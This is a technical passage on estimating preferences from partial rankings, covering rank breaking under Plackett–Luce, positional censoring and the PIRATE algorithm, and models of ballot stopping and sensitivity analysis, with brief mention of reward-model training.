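The rule works because Plackett–Luce builds a ranking one choice at a time. Whenever A and D are both available, the odds that the person picks A rather than D are w_A to w_D. Counting the chosen item as beating every remaining item preserves these odds. If we leave out some of those items, the count depends on later choices, which also depend on the weights.

Suppose A, B, C, D and E have weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and everyone lists their top two items. The true odds that A beats D are 4 to 1. The table shows the odds in the pooled comparisons under six ways of breaking the lists into pairs.

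| Comparisons taken from each list | Number | Odds that A beats D | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item against the other four | 4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Second item against the three unlisted items | 3 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Both of the above | 7 | 4.0 | Yes |
| First item against second item only | 1 | 1.5 | No |
| First against second, and second against the unlisted items | 4 | 2.9 | No |
| Both listed items against the unlisted items only | 6 | 5.0 | No |

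The method in the last row drops only one comparison out of seven, but it still makes A's advantage look too large. When D comes first, A is second 44% of the time, whereas when A comes first, D is second only 17% of the time. Dropping the comparison therefore removes about 28% of A's losses to D but only about 10% of D's losses to A.

An analyst who wants fewer comparisons can pair each chosen item with one opponent picked at random from all the items below it. Each opponent then counts equally on average, so the estimates remain consistent. Always picking the next item down generally makes the estimates inconsistent. Azari Soufiani and colleagues showed in 2013 that comparing only neighbours in a full ranking is consistent only if all the items have the same weight.

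The rule also depends on the Plackett–Luce model. For latent-utility models with symmetric noise, such as a normal distribution, the 2014 paper shows that the only consistent breaking uses every pair in a full ranking. A top-k list that leaves out two or more items doesn't give the order of those items, so no breaking of such lists is consistent under a normal model. If the noise is the mirror image of Plackett–Luce's, the rule is reversed, and each item must be compared with everything above it. For the list "A, B", the only safe comparison is then A against B, which is unsafe under Plackett–Luce.

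### When using every pair goes wrong

Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that using every available pair is consistent for full rankings and top-k lists, while Khetan and Oh say that it is not consistent for partial orders in general. These results are compatible because the available pairs in a full ranking include each item against everything below it, which satisfies the rule. The same is true of each listed item in a top-k list, but other partial orders can lack some of these pairs.

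Suppose the 1,000 voters from the earlier example, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, name their two favourites in no particular order. A voter who names A and B reveals that both beat C, but not which of the two is better. The analyst can therefore compare that voter's first choice only with C, not with their second choice. Of the 1,000 voters, 514 leave out C, 325 leave out B and 161 leave out A. Fitting Bradley–Terry to every available pair gives weights of about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.17, and more voters would not bring these closer to the true weights.

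Khetan and Oh find the usable comparisons in a partial order by looking for *separators*. A separator is an item that has a known order relative to every other item and has at least one item below it. Every listed item in a top-k list is a separator, except the last one when the list names all the items.

In one example, A is above B and D, B is above C, both C and D are above E, and E is above F. This ranking implies 13 pairwise comparisons. Only A and E are separators, so the analyst can use the five comparisons of A with the items below it and the comparison of E with F, but must discard the other seven.

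Some partial orders have no separators. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, give a six-item example with 12 known comparisons, none of which is usable. They compare sets of items instead. In the example, two items rank above the other four and one ranks below the other five, leaving three in the middle. The method calculates the probability that the top two beat the other four, summing over both orders of the top two, and then the probability that the middle three beat the last one. Larger sets take more computing time but need less data to reach the same accuracy.

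### How much each comparison should count

Any breaking that follows the rule is consistent, but some are more precise than others. Khetan and Oh weight each comparison by 1/(m − p), where m is the number of items on offer and p is the position of the separator. The separator is compared with the m − p items below it, so every choice has the same total weight. If someone ranks A first and B second out of five items, A's four comparisons each get a weight of 1/4 and B's three each get 1/3.

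For top-k lists, they prove an upper limit on the typical error in the log-weights. With n items and person j listing kⱼ of them, the root-mean-square error is, with high probability and enough data, at most

$$\frac{16(1+e^{2b})^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{n \log n}{\sum_j k_j}}$$

where b is the largest difference between two items' log-weights. The number α measures how well the sets of items on offer connect the items to one another. It is 1 when everyone chooses from all the items, but can be as small as about 1/n² when the sets overlap only like links in a chain. The proof uses slightly different multipliers, of 1/m.

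The formula shows how the error changes with the amount of data, but greatly overstates how large the error is. Even if no item's weight is more than 2.7 times another's, the constant in front is over 1,100. The bound depends mostly on the total number of listed items, so 1,000 people who each list four items count for as much as 2,000 who each list two. Khetan and Oh also prove a lower limit on the error of unbiased estimators. It differs from the upper limit only by a logarithmic factor and a constant when the items are well connected and their weights aren't too far apart.

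In simulations with 1,024 items, where each person chose from a random 128, breaking the lists into comparisons with these multipliers was as accurate as using the full likelihood, and more accurate than counting all comparisons equally. The multipliers matter most when people choose from sets of very different sizes. In one simulation, 1,024 people listed their best eight of 128 items, while 81,920 people each chose between two. The top-eight lists produced about a million comparisons, which outweighed the 81,920 direct choices when all comparisons counted equally. The mean squared error was then about ten times as large as with the multipliers.

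Accuracy also depends on which items people rank. Estimates from top-k lists were much less accurate for unpopular items, because those items rarely appear near the top. When people instead ranked their eight least favourite items, about 200 of the strongest items never appeared in a usable comparison.

Zhao and Xia tried giving more influence to pairs of items with similar estimated weights, which is allowed if "A beats B" and "B beats A" count equally. In simulations with ten items and many rankings, their method was more accurate than Khetan and Oh's but slower. A method that came closer to the full likelihood was even more accurate, but also even slower.

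### When list length varies

Khetan and Oh fix the shape of each partial order in advance, so their theorems don't cover voters who decide when to stop ranking.

Breaking top-k lists of varying lengths into pairwise comparisons is consistent if people's decisions to stop depend only on the items they have already listed, because each choice gives the right odds whatever came before it. For instance, breaking is consistent in the example of 1,000 voters, even though A's supporters stop early more often than the rest.

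| Comparison | Wins and losses from first choices | From second choices | Total | Odds | True odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 500–300 | 100–60 | 600–360 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| A against C | 500–200 | 171–69 | 671–269 | 2.49 | 2.50 |
| B against C | 300–200 | 60–40 | 360–240 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The small difference in the second row comes from rounding. The 500 one-name ballots are essential here because they contribute A's missing first-choice wins. But if where a voter stops depends on how they would order the unlisted items, breaking lists into pairs fails in the same way as the full likelihood.

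### Rankings in the training of language models

Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which responses people prefer, then use its scores to train a language model. People may rank several responses to the same prompt. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, on training language models to follow instructions, as an example of breaking such rankings into all possible pairs.

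Both approaches are still in use. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models as pervasive in this stage of training. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that breaking a ranking into all its pairs keeps the data but discards their joint structure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) favours fitting whole rankings, partly because ranking five responses takes annotators less time than judging ten pairs separately. It also says that whole rankings reveal an absolute scale of reward, but this is wrong for Plackett–Luce because adding the same amount to every response's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

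If people rank all the responses and the Plackett–Luce model is right, using every pair follows the rule and adds no bias, but it gives long rankings a lot of influence. A ranking of nine responses involves only eight choices but produces 36 pairs, while a ranking of four involves three choices and produces six pairs. Khetan and Oh's multipliers would reduce the ratio of the two rankings' total weights from 6 to about 2.7.

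Keeping only the best and worst response from each ranking would break the rule. Of the 1,000 voters, 300 have the ranking A, B, C and 75 have C, B, A, so A would appear to beat C by 4 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1.

### Recovering only the order

Sometimes an analyst has pairwise comparisons but doesn't know the items' positions in the original rankings. A website might store "A beat B" without recording whether A and B were someone's first and second choices or their fourth and ninth. The analyst then can't apply the rule for safe comparisons, but may still be able to recover the order of the items.

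Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues study a hidden process that picks two positions in a ranking at random, regardless of which items are in them, and reveals which of the two items ranks higher. The analyst doesn't know how often it picks each pair of positions. Under Plackett–Luce, whichever of two items has the larger weight still wins most of their recorded comparisons, but its share of wins is biased, as in the example with weights of 14, 5 and 1.

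The proof pairs each ranking that has A in second place and B in fourth with the ranking that swaps them. If A has the larger weight, the first ranking is more probable. The hidden process is equally likely to reveal second and fourth place in either ranking, so it records more wins for A than for B. The same is true for every other pair of positions.

*Copeland's method* turns these majorities into an order by ranking items by how many others each one beats by a majority. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that this method recovers the correct order as the data grow, as do methods that look for the order contradicting the fewest comparisons.

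They suspected that most other methods, including a Bradley–Terry fit, would also be consistent. Migali and colleagues' simulation of people's three best and three worst items, described earlier, suggests otherwise. Its pooled comparisons have the same expected proportions as those from a process that picks six pairs of positions equally often, and the Bradley–Terry fit did not find the correct order even with millions of rankings.

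In other populations, the majority of recorded comparisons between two items can favor the wrong one, as an earlier example showed. In a more extreme case from Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues, 80% of people rank the items A, B, C, 10% rank them B, C, A and 10% rank them C, B, A. The process reveals only second and third place. A is never second, so it appears only when it is last. It therefore loses every recorded comparison, although 80% of people put it first.

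### Positional censoring

Migali and colleagues extend this approach to more kinds of data and more models. In what they call *positional censoring*, a rule determines which positions in each person's ranking the analyst can compare. For example, the analyst might learn only that the first item beats the second and the third beats the fourth. The rule can vary from person to person, and the analyst needn't know it. A top-k list is a special case where the analyst can compare each of the first k positions with every position below it.

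Migali and colleagues assume *strict complete consensus* instead of Plackett–Luce. This means that the items have one true order, and if i comes before j in it, swapping the two in any ranking that places i above j makes the ranking less probable. Plackett–Luce with distinct weights and the Mallows model with the Kendall distance both satisfy this, but a population with opposed camps usually doesn't. Migali and colleagues also assume that every possible ranking has some chance of occurring. They show that without either assumption, two different true orders can produce exactly the same data.

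Their algorithm, PIRATE, looks for the k best items and their order. An error probability δ, such as 5%, sets how cautious it is. With T rankings of n items, it works as follows:

1. For each pair of items, count the recorded wins on each side. Let N be the total number of comparisons between them.
2. Calculate the margin √(ln(3Tn/δ)/N).
3. Draw an arrow from i to j if i's share of the wins is more than 1/2 plus the margin.
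4. Fill in the implied arrows. If arrows lead from A to B and from B to C, add one from A to C.
5. Count the arrows leaving each item. If the highest counts are n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to n − k, stop and report those items in that order. Otherwise, collect more data.

Migali and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually stops and that its answer is correct with probability above 1 − δ.

Suppose the weights are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data show only which of each person's top two items came first. The table shows roughly how many people's comparisons PIRATE needs before it can draw each arrow with δ = 5%, if the wins match their expected shares.

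| Pair | People who reveal a comparison | Share won by the better item | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 51% | 58.3% | 3,800 |
| A and C | 33% | 61.5% | 3,100 |
| B and C | 16% | 53.3% | 93,000 |

PIRATE can identify A as the best item with about 4,000 people, but it needs far more to separate B from C. If the data included every comparison, B would beat C 60% of the time, and about 1,200 people would be enough to separate them.

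The theory summarises the difficulty of a pair in one number, c, which is the share of people who reveal a comparison multiplied by the square of the difference between the two items' shares of the wins. For B and C, c is 0.161 × (0.533 − 0.467)², or about 1/1,400. When the goal is the full order, let c* be the smallest c among neighbours in the true order. The expected number of rankings that PIRATE needs is at most

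$$\frac{128}{c^*}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{96\,n}{c^*\,\delta}\right)$$

If the goal is to identify only the top k items, c* covers neighbouring items within the top k and the easiest way to link each lower item to the kth item.

Migali and colleagues also show that, for small enough c*, any algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least ln(1/(4δ))/(16c*) rankings in the hardest case. The upper and lower limits depend on c* in the same way apart from logarithms, so PIRATE is close to optimal in theory. The limits are still far apart in practice, at about 2.8 million people and 141 people in this example.

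Disagreement between people can make the order easier to learn. If everyone held the ranking A, B, C and revealed only their top two, C would never appear. Migali and colleagues show that, for a three-item Mallows model with top-two lists, their bound on the number of rankings needed is smallest when people disagree somewhat.

### Why common methods fail

Migali and colleagues give examples where the majority in each pair is right but a standard method gets the order wrong. One such method compares every item with a single reference item. Suppose 1,000 people hold these rankings and reveal only the order of their top two:

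| Ranking | People | Recorded comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 392 | A beats B |
| A, C, B | 168 | A beats C |
| B, A, C | 168 | B beats A |
| B, C, A | 112 | B beats C |
| C, A, B | 112 | C beats A |
| C, B, A | 48 | C beats B |

B beats A in 30% of their comparisons and C beats A in 40%, so comparing both with A makes C look better than B, even though B beats C by 112 to 48 in direct comparisons. Rank Centrality, which scores items by simulating a random walk from losers to winners, can make the same mistake when one item is much stronger than the rest. The walk spends most of its time at the strongest item, so the other items' scores depend mainly on how often they beat it.

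A version of the Borda count that ranks items by their overall share of wins can put them in the wrong order even under Plackett–Luce. Suppose items A, B, C and D have weights 0.5, 0.49, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the data compare first place with second and third place with fourth. A and B usually take the first two places, so A wins only about 51% of its comparisons. C is usually third and wins about 97%, nearly all against D, so the method ranks C above A. A wins about two-thirds of its comparisons with C, but these occur in only 1.5% of rankings.

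In experiments, PIRATE did about as well as these methods when the data compared random pairs from a set of ten items, and on ratings of 25 popular films. It did slightly better on the sushi rankings when the data included only people's three best and three worst items. The film test is hard to interpret, because the "true" order came from average ratings by people who had chosen which films to rate. The experiments also used a simplified version of PIRATE that draws an arrow for any majority, however small, so they don't test the cautious margins behind the guarantee. This version is close to Copeland's method with implied arrows added.

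### The hidden rule must ignore preferences

PIRATE needs very little information about the hidden rule, but the rule must be independent of people's rankings, meaning that positions must be missing completely at random. This is a stronger assumption than the full likelihood needs for top-k lists.

In the example with 1,000 voters, if a data file records comparisons only between candidates that a voter ranked explicitly, the one-name ballots contribute nothing, and B wins most of its remaining comparisons with A, just as in an analysis of only the full ballots. With a few thousand voters in the same proportions, PIRATE would wrongly draw an arrow from B to A. PIRATE is therefore better suited to data where a website or questionnaire determined which positions to compare than to data where people chose when to stop ranking.

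## Modelling list length together with preferences

If people stop ranking because of the items they leave out, an analyst can try to add a model of stopping to the likelihood and estimate it along with the preferences. But the lists contain too little information to do this without further assumptions.

### Why the lists can't reveal the stopping rule

With r items there are r − 1 distinct list lengths, because naming all but one item amounts to a full ranking. A model with no restrictions gives each of the r! rankings its own probability of stopping at each length. For each ranking these probabilities add up to 1, so Nakamura and colleagues count r!(r − 2) free parameters, which is 360 for five items and over a trillion for 14. Five items allow only 205 different lists, so even unlimited data would give only 204 free proportions, too few to determine the 360 parameters as well as those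 of the preference model.

If everyone names at least one item, the lists give the first-choice shares exactly, whatever the stopping rule, but they give only limits for later choices. Of the 500 voters in the earlier example who put A first, 270 report B second, 20 report C second and 210 stop. Between 270 and 480 of the 500 prefer B to C, and for each number in that range, some stopping rule fits the data perfectly.

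A better-fitting model of stopping doesn't solve this. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that any fitted model in which data are missing not at random has a counterpart in which they are missing at random. Their proof covers incomplete data in general, including top-k lists, where a voter who stops after two names is like a patient who drops out of a trial after two visits. The counterpart keeps the original model's predictions for the observed lists but assumes, for the unlisted items, that people who stopped would have continued like those who wrote the same names and went on. The two models therefore fit the lists equally well but make different predictions about the missing ranks.

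Molenberghs and colleagues note that the twin usually doesn't belong to a standard family such as Plackett–Luce or Mallows. An analyst can rule the twin out by insisting on a standard family, but that choice is itself an assumption.

### Making similar rankings stop alike

Nakamura and colleagues assume that people with similar rankings stop at similar rates. Their method allows any model of the full rankings, and in their experiments they use the Mallows model and mixtures of it. Write φ(π, k) for the probability that someone with ranking π lists k items. The method minimises

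$$-\sum_{j} \log\left[\sum_{\pi \in C(\tau_j)} \varphi(\pi, k_j)\,P(\pi;\theta)\right] + \lambda \sum_{\pi \sim \pi'} \sum_{k} \left[\varphi(\pi,k) - \varphi(\pi',k)\right]^2$$

The first part is the negative log-likelihood of the observed lists. The second is a penalty over every pair of rankings one adjacent swap apart, written π ∼ π′; with five items there are 240 such pairs. When λ is zero, stopping is unrestricted. When λ is very large, every ranking has the same stopping probabilities, so the data are missing completely at random.

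The EM algorithm from the section on Mallows models needs two changes:

1. In the E-step, divide each list among its completions in proportion to φ(π, k)P(π), rather than P(π) alone.
2. In the M-step, refit the preference model as usual, then refit the stopping probabilities with the penalty.

Suppose we currently estimate that 60% of A's supporters prefer B to C, and that 10% of those who prefer B stop after one name, compared with 90% of those who prefer C. Ordinary EM would divide the 210 short ballots into 126 with B second and 84 with C second. The new E-step divides them in the ratio 0.1 × 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.4, or 1 to 6, which gives 30 with B second and 180 with C second.

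The calculation for the stopping probabilities always finds the global optimum, but the whole algorithm can settle on a local one, so the researchers start it from ten different centres. They choose λ by cross-validation, fitting on half the lists and checking predictions on the other half.

The penalty alone can't identify the right stopping rule. If the preference model is flexible enough to fit any data, it can fit the 500 ballots perfectly with 42% of each group stopping, and that solution has no penalty. The method would then estimate that 93% prefer B to C, the same result as assuming the lists are missing at random. The estimate can differ only if the preference model restricts which rankings are plausible.

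### Simulations and the 1980 election

Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on simulated populations like those in the section on discarding partial rankings, where people either rank all five items or name only a favourite. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 rankings for each setting. They compared the method with one from Busse and colleagues, which assumes that the censoring process is ignorable.

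In the first simulation, the population's concentration c was 1, but the full rankings resembled draws from a Mallows model with concentration 0.8, 1 or 1.2. At 0.8 and 1.2, where stopping depended on the ranking, the joint method estimated the distributions of both full rankings and observed lists more accurately than the standard method. At 1, where stopping was unrelated to preferences, it did worse because it estimated hundreds of unnecessary stopping probabilities.

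The full rankings alone couldn't reveal this error, as the section on discarding partial rankings explained. The short lists make the correction possible because they supply the missing first choices. Under a Mallows model with c = 1, each item's share of first choices is 0.37 times that of the item above it in the central ranking. Among full rankings with an apparent concentration of 1.2, the factor is 0.30. If the population follows a Mallows model, everyone's first choices together give the correct value of c.

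This also explains why the estimates of full rankings were about equally accurate with and without the penalty, even though the penalty consistently improved the estimated distribution of observed lists compared with unrestricted stopping.

In the second simulation, two equal camps completed their lists at different rates. The joint method assigned people to camps more accurately whenever the rates differed. It estimated the distribution of full rankings better than the standard method only in the most extreme case, where 98% of one camp and 42% of the other completed their lists. Even then, leaving out the penalty gave better estimates of the full rankings.

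The researchers then fitted three-group Mallows mixtures to samples of ballots from the 1980 psychologists' election and compared the predicted lists with those on 3,000 other ballots.

| Ballots used for fitting | Joint method compared with the standard method | Joint method compared with unrestricted stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or 500 | About equal | Much better |
| 1,000 | Better | Better |
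| 5,000 or 10,000 | Better | About equal |

The penalty therefore prevents overfitting in small samples and becomes unnecessary in large ones. The gain over the standard method is harder to interpret. That method predicted the lists using the same distribution of lengths for every ranking, so it couldn't reproduce the differences in first choices between short and long ballots. A model in which stopping depends only on the names already written could also have reproduced those differences. The gain is more evidence that the unlisted ranks aren't missing completely at random, but it can't show that they are missing not at random, or that the joint method recovered them correctly.

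### Drawing a length or choosing to stop

Awadelkarim and Ugander want to generate realistic lists, for example to simulate how a new admissions policy would work, so they need to model list length even if it is ignorable. They compare two families of models.

*Composite models* draw a length k and a ranking, then cut the ranking to that length. With Plackett–Luce preferences, the probability of a list is

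$$P(\tau) = P(k) \prod_{t=1}^{k} \frac{w_{x_t}^{(k)}}{W_t^{(k)}}$$

where W with subscript t is the total weight of the items still available at step t. The simplest version uses the same weights for every length. Another lets length and preferences both depend on recorded characteristics of the household. The most flexible, shown here, has separate weights for people who wrote lists of different lengths, with an optional penalty that keeps the weights for neighbouring lengths similar.

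*Augmented models* add an "end of list" option, which people can choose at any step like another item. If this option has weight e at step t, the probability of a list is

$$P(\tau) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{k} \frac{w_{x_t}}{W_t + e_t}\right) \times \frac{e_{k+1}}{W_{k+1} + e_{k+1}}$$

The simplest version uses the same value of e at every position. In a second version, e varies by position, and in a third, the items' weights vary by position too.

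Awadelkarim and Ugander fitted these models to seven datasets from San Francisco.

| Dataset | Lists | Items | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 Board of Supervisors | 33,394 | 3 | 2.04 |
| 2019 District Attorney | 193,492 | 4 | 2.32 |
| 2019 Board of Supervisors | 23,698 | 4 | 2.06 |
| 2019 Mayor | 178,924 | 7 | 2.58 |
| 2018 Mayor | 253,866 | 8 | 2.52 |
| 2017–18 kindergarten places | 3,503 | 152 | 9.28 |
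| 2018–19 kindergarten places | 3,544 | 152 | 9.97 |

They scored each model on held-out lists, then generated 100 artificial datasets from each and compared them with the real dataset. No model did best on every measure.

| Measure | Best models |
|---|---|
| Probability of held-out ballots | All weights vary by position |
| Probability of held-out school lists | Four models about equal |
| Distribution of list lengths | Composite models, and an end option that varies by position |
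| Distribution of first choices | All weights vary by position |
| Simulated school assignments | Separate weights for each length, and all weights vary by position |

The model with a single weight for the end option had the worst fit. The model that used household characteristics had the second-worst fit on the school data because it wrongly assumed that lengths follow a Poisson distribution. In the school simulations, the composite model with independent length gave too few students one of their top choices. Awadelkarim and Ugander suggest that when everyone shares the same weights, too many simulated families compete for the same schools.

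The model that fit the ballots best generated full-length lists in the election shown, where voters ranked 2.5 of eight candidates on average. This is hard to explain, because a model that gives real short ballots a high probability should also generate short ballots.

### Which of these models are missing at random

The conditions from the section on ignorability divide the models in a way that doesn't match the two families.

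| Model | Condition satisfied |
|---|---|
| Length drawn independently | Missing completely at random |
| Length depends on recorded characteristics | Missing completely at random among people with the same characteristics |
| Separate weights for each length | Generally missing not at random |
| End option, all three versions | Missing at random |

In the augmented models, the chance of stopping depends on the current position and on which items remain. The items already listed determine both, so people who have listed the same items are equally likely to stop, whatever they think of the others. *An autocomplete model for elections* also satisfies the condition, because it bases the chance of stopping after a candidate on the share of ballots naming that candidate that list no one after them.

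A model can instead use separate Plackett–Luce weights for each list length. Molenberghs, Michiels and colleagues (1998) show in *Monotone missing data and pattern-mixture models* that data in this kind of model are missing at random exactly when people who stopped have the same distribution of next choices as everyone who listed the same items and continued. Separate weights generally break this condition, because each group's weights also determine how the model orders the items that group left out.

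Fitting separate weights to each list length can make the estimates worse, even when the unlisted preferences are missing at random. This happens in the example of 1,000 voters, where 80% of A's supporters and 20% of the others name only a favourite. The 500 one-name ballots give weights of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 for A, B and C, and the full ballots give 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. The model then predicts that 91% of those who named only B prefer A to C. The true figure is 71%, the same as among B's supporters who gave full rankings.

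Molenberghs, Michiels and colleagues describe models with separate parameters for each group as chronically under-identified, because the data don't show what people who stopped would have written next. They also report the statistician Roderick Little's argument that this approach is more honest because it separates what the data can estimate from what the analyst must assume. Models that instead let stopping depend on hidden preferences, such as Nakamura and colleagues' model, can hide the problem, although a nearly flat likelihood often reveals it.

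### When length is informative but harmless

In the augmented models, the items' weights affect both what people list and when they stop. A popular item leaves less competition for the end option once someone has listed it, so its supporters stop earlier. List length therefore contains information about preferences, but ignoring it causes no bias. Each choice splits into two parts:

$$\frac{w_i}{W + e} = \frac{W}{W + e} \times \frac{w_i}{W}$$

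The first factor is the probability of continuing, and the second is the ordinary Plackett–Luce probability of choosing item i. The product of the second factors over all choices is the usual top-k likelihood. If an augmented model with constant item weights is correct, this likelihood gives consistent estimates of the weights, and including the first factors only makes those estimates more precise.

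The precision gained by modelling list length can be small. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and everyone names at least one item. If the end option has a weight of 0.5 after the first name, 50% of people who name A first stop there, compared with 42% for B and 38% for C. Using the lengths reduces the variance of the estimated log-ratio of A's weight to B's by about 8%.

Using list lengths can also introduce bias if the formula for stopping is wrong. In the example of 1,000 voters, A's supporters stop more often for reasons unrelated to the weights. A model that adds an end option after the first name attributes this difference to A's popularity and estimates weights of about 0.56, 0.26 and 0.18. The ordinary likelihood gives the correct 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. An analyst who wants only the preferences, and believes that the lists are missing at random, usually has little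 reason to model length, but simulating lists requires it.

### Trying several stopping rules

When the lists may be missing not at random, an analyst can do a *sensitivity analysis* by assuming a stopping rule, fitting the preferences, and repeating this for other plausible rules. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*, a study of an internet-based trial to help people stop smoking, recommends this over estimating the stopping rule from the data, because such estimates depend heavily on the assumed distributions and on a few unusual observations.

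The trial's outcome is yes or no, like the choice between B and C for second place. The analysis fixes the odds ratio of having the outcome recorded between people whose outcome is yes and those whose outcome is no. It refits the model at nine values of the log odds ratio from −4 to 4, where zero means that outcomes are missing at random.

The table applies the same idea to the 500 voters who put A first in an electorate of 1,000. The other 500 all give full rankings. Each row is based on a different assumed split of the 210 short ballots, with Plackett–Luce fitted to the completed rankings. The odds ratio is the odds of stopping for voters with C second divided by the odds for voters with B second.

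| Short ballots with B second | Odds ratio for stopping | A's supporters who prefer B to C | Weights of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 0 | 96% | 0.49, 0.39, 0.12 |
| 196 | 1 | 93% | 0.49, 0.38, 0.13 |
| 105 | 13.5 | 75% | 0.50, 0.34, 0.17 |
| 30 (the truth) | 81 | 60% | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 0 | Unlimited | 54% | 0.50, 0.29, 0.21 |

The second row differs slightly from the 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15 found earlier because it divides the short ballots in the same proportions as A's other supporters voted, while the ordinary likelihood divides them according to the fitted weights.

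In every row, A has the largest weight, B comes second, and most of A's supporters prefer B to C. The size of B's advantage is much less certain. The claim that B's weight is at least twice C's holds only if at least about half of the short ballots would have put B second. That proportion is the claim's *tipping point*, which *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* (2026) suggests finding by trying increasingly extreme values.

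B and C stay in the same order under every rule only because so many voters completed their ballots. If just 135 had ranked B second and 10 had ranked C second, while 355 stopped after their first choice, the share preferring B to C could be anywhere from 27% to 98%.

Choosing a plausible range is the hardest part. A range of −4 to 4 on the log scale, which corresponds to odds ratios from about 1/55 to 55, seems wide but excludes the true value of 81 here. An odds ratio of 55 would still have given an estimate of 62%, close to the true 60%.

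One guide is how strongly stopping depends on first choices, which everyone reports. In the 1980 election, the odds of casting a full ballot were about 1.2 times as high for Kiesler's supporters as for everyone else, and they were lower by a similar factor for Iscoe's. If the unlisted candidates affected stopping about as much, an odds ratio of 3 would be an extreme assumption. This comparison is only a guide, because a motive such as embarrassment about a second choice might not show up in first choices.

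According to *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression*, estimated effects in studies that compare two groups are more sensitive when the missing answers differ from the observed ones in opposite directions in each group. An analyst testing whether a candidate gains from a higher place on the ballot should therefore let the stopping rule differ between the two ballot orders.

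### Sensitivity checks in election research

Election researchers already use parts of this approach. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) extends short Scottish ballots one place at a time, using the next choices on longer ballots that begin the same way, and then repeats its analysis of 1,070 elections. It studies the requirement that large groups of voters who prefer the same candidates win a fair share of seats. In the original data, this requirement rarely distinguished good voting methods from bad ones. Completing the ballots changed little, so short ballots don't seem to be the main reason for that result.

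That completion method assumes that the lists are missing at random, so the check covers only one stopping rule. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) compares several in simulations. In one, voters shorten their ballots at random, with 34% naming one of four candidates and 20% naming two. In another, they stop for ideological reasons.

Real full ballots can be used to partly check the completions. In 282 Scottish elections with seven candidates, *An autocomplete model for elections* learned which candidates tend to follow which from ballots with at most four names, then generated full ballots. The generated ballots were closer to the real full ballots than short ballots completed at random, while methods based on candidates' positions or head-to-head results did worse than random completion. This shows that the patterns on short ballots also help describe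 voters who ranked everyone, but not how the voters who stopped would have continued, because none of the real full ballots came from them.

### Asking some people for the rest

A small follow-up survey can estimate the share of A's supporters who prefer B to C, which ordinary ballots can't do however many are collected. Suppose a researcher picks 50 of the 210 voters who named only A, at random, and asks each for a second choice. About seven would say B. Applying that 14% to all 210 gives an estimate that 60% of A's supporters prefer B to C, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 63%. Without the follow-up, the share could be anywhere from 54% to 96%.

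Each follow-up answer should count 4.2 times, because the 50 people who answered represent all 210 who stopped. Simply adding the 50 new rankings to the original 290 and treating the other 160 voters as missing at random would underweight the follow-up answers and give 277 out of 340, or 81%. A model with separate preferences for people who stopped would also work, since the follow-up supplies the information it previously lacked.

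If ten of the 50 refuse to answer, the second choices of the 42 voters they represent remain unknown, which widens the range of possible results by about eight percentage points.

When researchers can't contact the same people again, as with secret ballots, they can ask a random part of a survey sample for full rankings from the start. With 100 of A's supporters, the margin of error would be about ten points. It is less than four points for the 50 follow-up interviews combined with the 290 full ballots already collected. Either design works only if people answer the extra questions sincerely.
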